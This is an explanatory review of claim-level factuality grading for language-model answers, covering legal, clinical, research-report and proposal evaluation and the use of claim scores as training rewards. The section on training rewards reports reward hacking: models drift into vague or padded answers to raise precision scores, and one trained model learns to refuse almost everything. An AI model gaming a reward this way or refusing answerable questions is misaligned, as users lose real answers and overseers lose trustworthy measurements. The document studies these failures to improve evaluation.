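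The two kinds of correction depend on different assumptions. Solving for p works even if the labelled claims are more or less accurate overall than the rest, provided the verifier's error rates are the same for both. Prediction-powered inference allows the error rates to differ between models, but it needs human labels for a random sample of each model's claims. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, which was outside its 95% interval. Neither method can correct mistakes in the human labels.

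### Validating a score before using it

Norman and colleagues recommend correcting agreement for chance, swapping the order of answers, repeating each judgement at least three times and testing on at least two kinds of benchmark. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model. For claim-level scores, a team could combine their advice into this procedure:

1. **Decide what the score is for.** Write down what it should measure and the smallest difference that would change a decision. A team choosing between two models might care about a gap of five points but not one point.
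2. **Collect a random sample of real questions.** Include answers from every model under comparison. Set aside some of the questions for a final test.
3. **Have people label claims.** Two people should check each claim against evidence without seeing the verifier's verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. Report how often the first two agreed, using kappa. They should also read some whole answers, to find claims that the splitter lost or invented.
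4. **Grade the same answers at least three times.** Repeat the splitting and searching as well as the verdicts. If the scores vary by more than the difference that matters, average several runs.
5. **Calculate the true and false positive rates for each model.** This takes more labels than it may seem. If a model's precision is 90%, 100 labelled claims contain only about ten false ones, and the margin of error on an FPR of 40% is then about 30 points. With 200 false claims it is about seven, or more if they come from few answers.
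6. **Try to break the score.** Add true but irrelevant claims, change one important fact, delete another and rewrite the answer in a more confident style. The score should fall when the answer gets worse and shouldn't rise because of padding or style. If the verifier belongs to the same family as one of the models, repeat the test with a verifier from another family.
7. **Correct the score and calculate the interval.** Resample questions, and include the uncertainty from the human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does both by resampling whole papers and drawing new values for the judge's error rates each time.
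8. **Check the result on the questions set aside.** See whether the corrected scores lead to the same decision as the human labels. If they don't, or if the verifier accepts false claims almost as often as true ones, use the human labels alone.

The results apply only to the combination of models, splitter, verifier and evidence that the team tested. Changing any of these can change the error rates, so the team should label a fresh sample before comparing new scores with old ones.

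## Use in law, medicine, research and model training

Claim checking is limited by what there is to check against. A lawyer can compare an answer about a contract with the contract, and a doctor can compare a discharge summary with the patient's record. A proposal for new research has no such document, because nobody has done the research yet.

### Contracts

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, describe a grader for answers to questions about contracts. Unlike DeCE, it doesn't need an attorney to write a reference answer to each question. The team, from the legal software company Robin AI and from Amazon, began by asking four lawyers how they review an answer. The lawyers described much the same routine, in which they break the answer into assertions, compare each one with the contract, ask whether it is relevant, and look for anything the answer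 left out. One of them searches the contract for key words to find passages the answer missed.

LeMAJ copies this routine in a single prompt. The judge reads the contract, the question and the answer, and splits the answer into "Legal Data Points", which are self-contained pieces of information much like claims. It labels a point incorrect if it contains a factual error, irrelevant if it is true but doesn't help answer the question, and correct otherwise. It then adds any important points that the answer omitted and labels them missing. One of the paper's examples is an answer about payment terms:

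| Legal Data Point | Label |
|---|---|
| Payment terms depend on the schedule in the Statement of Services. | correct |
| The customer must pay an invoice within 45 days of receiving it. | correct |
| The order form may set different terms. | irrelevant |
| The supplier may suspend services if payment is late, unless the parties are in dispute. | missing |

The scores come from counting the labels:

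- correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)
- precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)
- recall = correct / (correct + missing)
- relevance = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

"Precision" here means the share of the true content that is relevant, not factual precision. The payment answer has a correctness of 2/2, or 1. Its precision and recall are both 2/3, so its relevance is 0.67.

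These formulas handle padding better than plain factual precision does. Suppose the judge labels "Marie Curie was a scientist" irrelevant, the uranium claim incorrect and polonium missing. The Curie answer then has five correct points, and its correctness and relevance are both 0.83. Adding three true but trivial claims leaves correctness at 0.83 and lowers relevance to 0.67. Readers need both scores, because incorrect points don't count towards relevance and an answer full of errors could still have a high relevance score.

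Enguehard and colleagues compared LeMAJ with lawyers' marks on two collections. One was a proprietary set of roughly a thousand questions about nine types of contract. The other had 150 questions from LegalBench, a public legal benchmark, plus 20 answers the researchers deliberately made wrong or partly wrong. The table shows correlations with the lawyers' marks. DeepEval, a general set of judge prompts, ran on the same model as LeMAJ, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

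| Method | Relevance, proprietary | Relevance, LegalBench | Correctness, proprietary | Correctness, LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeMAJ | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Best DeepEval judge | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Best text comparison with a reference answer | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

LeMAJ did best throughout, but three of its four correlations are modest. The fourth, 0.70, is probably high largely because the 20 planted answers gave the judge some clear errors to find. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because LeMAJ's designers had refined it on their own contracts, while the DeepEval correctness judge got a few lines of instructions ending in "Evaluate the correctness of the answer."

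Real errors were rare, which makes accuracy a poor guide to how well a judge finds them. Lawyers labelled 2,144 points in one part of the proprietary data, and only 24 were incorrect. After training, a small model, Claude Haiku, agreed with about 82% of the lawyers' labels but labelled no points as incorrect. When the researchers added artificial errors to its training data, it labelled 23 points as incorrect, though not necessarily the same ones as the lawyers. For LeMAJ with the larger model, 90 of the 212 labelling errors that the researchers reviewed came from being too lenient about missing detail.

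The researchers also tested whether splitting answers into points helped human reviewers. Two lawyers marked the LegalBench answers on a five-point scale, and lawyers also labelled the same answers point by point in LeMAJ's interface. Agreement on correctness was 0.77 with the scale and 0.88 with LeMAJ, while agreement on relevance hardly changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. These figures seem to be the share of answers on which two reviewers agreed, with no allowance for chance, and the change of scale may explain part of the rise. The pattern still makes sense, because two lawyers reading the same short statement can usually agree on whether the contract supports it, but not on whether the client needed to know it.

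For everyday review, Enguehard and colleagues suggest using LeMAJ to clear the safest answers so that lawyers can concentrate on the rest. On the proprietary data, an answer passed if its correctness was 1 and its relevance was at least 0.80. This cleared 270 of 870 answers, which lawyers had also marked highly. The paper reports time savings of up to 50%, but that figure is for one type of contract. Its estimates for all nine types add up to about 107 hours of review before triage and 74 after, a saving of roughly 31%. These savings are projected from the share of answers cleared, and nobody has yet timed lawyers working this way.

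On LegalBench, 51 of 150 answers passed a slightly stricter test, and lawyers rated their correctness at 0.96 on average. The shortfall from a perfect 1.0 is equivalent to about two completely wrong answers among the 51, and no lawyer would have read them under this system.

### Patient records

Clinicians don't always agree on what a record supports, which limits how well anyone can test a verifier. In *VeriFact: Verifying Facts in LLM-Generated Clinical Text with Electronic Health Records* (2025), three clinicians judged whether a patient's notes supported each statement, failed to support it or didn't address it. This VeriFact is a different system from the one that repairs SAFE's claims.

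| Text | Agreement on single claims | Agreement on whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Written by people | 73.3% | 66.6% |

Splitting the text raised agreement by four to seven points, and seems to have also raised it among lawyers judging correctness. The figures may be lower for human writing because doctors mention things they saw or heard but never entered in the notes. Agreement was only 30.8% to 50.7% in some subsets of statements, chosen because at least one clinician had given a particular verdict. This selection itself lowers agreement, because it leaves out many statements on which the clinicians all agreed on a different verdict. Even so, one clinician's label looks like weak evidence in disputed cases.

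*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) describes FairSumEval, which extracts facts from a discharge summary and checks whether the patient's earlier records support them. Five clinicians each read a summary for a different hospital stay and checked four of its facts. They agreed with 19 of FairSumEval's 20 labels, including all ten "supported" labels. In the one disagreement, FairSumEval rejected a fact that the clinician considered supported.

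That kind of mistake is safer than accepting an invented diagnosis, which could harm a patient. But ten facts is a small sample. If a quarter of the facts that FairSumEval accepts were unsupported, a random ten would still all be supported about 6% of the time. The clinicians also read different records, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed.

Judging medical reasoning requires rules as well as records. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) has three models reach a verdict on each case by applying written decision rules. Each rule is tagged with its source: a named guideline or policy, established clinical knowledge, or a choice made for the benchmark. Clinicians reviewed 75 cases and agreed with the models' majority verdict in 64 of the 70 that had a defined label (κ = 0.87). They agreed in all 46 cases where the models were unanimous and in 18 of the 24 where the models split two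 to one. A hospital could therefore send the split cases to a clinician first.

However, the clinicians saw only the evidence that the models had pulled from the record. The designers chose this to spare the clinicians the database work, and they acknowledge that it makes the review less independent. If the models overlooked a blood test, the clinicians could not have seen it, so the 46 unanimous cases could contain undetected shared omissions.

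People can catch such omissions by checking the full record. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians compared 104 fact-checked summaries with their source records and judged 97 accurate. Most of the other seven involved rare illnesses or the timing of events over long periods. Splitting a summary into separate claims might make timing errors harder to catch. "The patient took warfarin" and "the patient had a bleed" can both be true even if the summary puts them in the wrong order, and the treatment may depend on that order.

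### Research reports

A model that writes a long research report usually cites web pages or papers, so a grader can check the report's claims against those sources. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), a judge pairs each claim with its cited source and scores how well the source supports the claim. The report receives two scores, the average support score and the share of pairs in which the source fully supports the claim.

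The judge considers each source separately, even when a claim cites several. Suppose a report cites one page for the year of Curie's second prize and another for the two elements. Neither page supports the whole claim, so a properly documented claim could earn two partial scores. *CompareDR* (2026) avoids this by instructing its judge to accept sources that jointly support a claim, but not to fill in a missing premise.

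If a grader checks only cited claims, removing the citations from a report's most doubtful statements could improve its score. *ReportBench* (2025), which builds its tasks from academic surveys, checks uncited claims separately. *DEER* traces an uncited claim back to the earlier claims it depends on and uses their citations. For example, a concluding sentence that Curie won prizes in two sciences might rest on two cited sentences a page earlier. *DEER* applies this method to 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields.

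A good citation doesn't make a claim true, and a bad one doesn't make it false. *CompareDR* therefore asks for two verdicts, one on the citation and one on the fact:

| Claim in the report | Cited source | Citation | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie won the 1911 prize for radium and polonium. | A page about the 1903 prize | insufficient | supported |
| Curie won the 1911 prize for uranium. | A careless web page that makes the same mistake | supported | contradicted |

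The judge can use other sources to decide whether a claim is correct, but not to decide whether the cited page supports it. A page that fails to load doesn't count as a contradiction. These distinctions matter to someone editing the report, because a correct claim with a bad citation needs a new footnote, while an incorrect claim needs to be removed.

A report with five well-cited claims could pass all of these checks and still leave out most of the subject. *DRBench Pro* (2026) builds a tree of the knowledge that a good report should contain, has a judge score the report against criteria for each part, and combines the results into scores for breadth and depth. These scores measure coverage, so they complement a citation check. Neither method replaces an expert reader, although the specialists in *DeepFact* also missed errors when they worked alone.

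### Research proposals

A research proposal can describe every earlier paper correctly even if its question isn't worth answering. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell better proposals from worse ones in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. It used experienced researchers' preferences instead of an answer key.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in reply to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

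Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched those of researchers outside the pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, preferences held with "strong" confidence matched 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

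The final benchmark has 92 pairs. It includes only strong-confidence preferences with a gap of at least two points, and no proposal appears more than ten times. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Both headline figures are uncertain. With 92 pairs, a model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. The human figure can combine different people's scores within a pair. For each proposal, the researchers drew a score at random from the two people who hadn't discussed it with the person who supplied the label, then checked which proposal scored higher. Where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs.

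Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its research question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. More reasoning raised its overall score from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest.

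Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people, but it is unclear what a higher score would mean. One commenter on *TASTE* argued that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule allowed researchers about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record what researchers preferred, not which projects would have produced useful results. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. The evidence supports using current models to check the facts in a research proposal, but not to choose which proposals to fund.

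### Claim scores as training rewards

Reinforcement learning can use a grade as a reward. A model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward is factual precision, the easiest way for the model to increase it is to say very little, since one safe claim is easier to get right than fifty.

Chen and colleagues used this reward:

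reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term is close to precision, but because of the added 1, an answer with a single true claim scores only 0.5, which discourages very short answers. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

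VeriScore took about two minutes to check one answer, which was a practical obstacle. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel on 32 graphics processors.

They compared this with training on a fixed set of answers, which takes less compute. In one version, the model imitated whichever of ten answers had the highest precision. In another, it did this and then learned from pairs of more and less accurate answers. Accurate answers tend to be shorter, so they used only pairs in which both answers were of similar length, to stop the model from learning to write shorter answers instead of more accurate ones. All versions started from Llama 3.1 8B, and the table gives averages over six sets of questions.

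| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitating precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reward for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| The same, with a small reward for detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| The same, with a large reward for detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

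The model lost a quarter of its correct detail when trained by imitation. Learning from pairs restored the detail but made the answers much less popular. Adding a reward for relevance avoided both problems and raised precision by 23.1 points. When the reward for detail was large, the model went back to the loose, general statements that had spoiled its answers when it was trained on precision alone.

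The formula suggests why this balance is easily upset. With no reward for detail and μ = 0.1, the Curie answer scores 6/8, or 0.75, plus 0.1 if the judge prefers it. Adding 13 true but pointless claims raises the first term to 19/21, or about 0.90. The padded answer would score higher even if the judge no longer preferred it.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce Chen and colleagues' method and four others, and none reproduced in full. Chen and colleagues' method raised precision by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on more varied questions, and the number of supported claims fell on both. This is weak evidence against the original result, because Amatya and colleagues had the resources for only a tenth of the published training and adjusted a small part of the model. They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the trained model's biographies. They did reproduce the accuracy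 gain of FLAME, an earlier method that learns from pairs, but not its finding that helpfulness was preserved. A judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of ordinary training only 37.7% of the time, against a published 51.2%.

Two of the methods, FAITH and KnowRL, reward short answers as a whole, and models trained with them can end up saying very little. FAITH's model, trained largely on short reference answers, had the highest precision on biographies in a common test of all five methods, at 37.4%. But it made an average of only 0.4 supported claims per biography, while the untrained model made 12. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 points on average, which is better than declining only when p is above two-thirds. In several of the reproduction runs, however, the model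 learned to refuse almost everything.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes another remedy for short answers, a reward that combines precision with coverage of a checklist of facts. The checklist comes from verified facts that the original model could already express. A second model estimates whether claims are true, so training needs no live search. This reward should discourage omissions, but only of facts the original model could already produce.

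*Only Say What You Know* describes an all-or-nothing alternative, which penalises an answer if the evidence contradicts any part of it. Padding an answer with true claims then doesn't raise its score. But this method could again favour short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with five claims would avoid the penalty 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time.

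Using a verifier's verdicts as a reward also passes its mistakes on to the trained model. Amatya and colleagues had two of their team label 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A model trained on these verdicts would often lose reward for saying something true, most likely when the evidence is hard to find. Chen and colleagues used different models for the reward and the final test to reduce the risk that the trained model would learn one verifier's tendencies, but both relied on VeriScore's method. Because of the cost, they did not have people check the trained model's answers.
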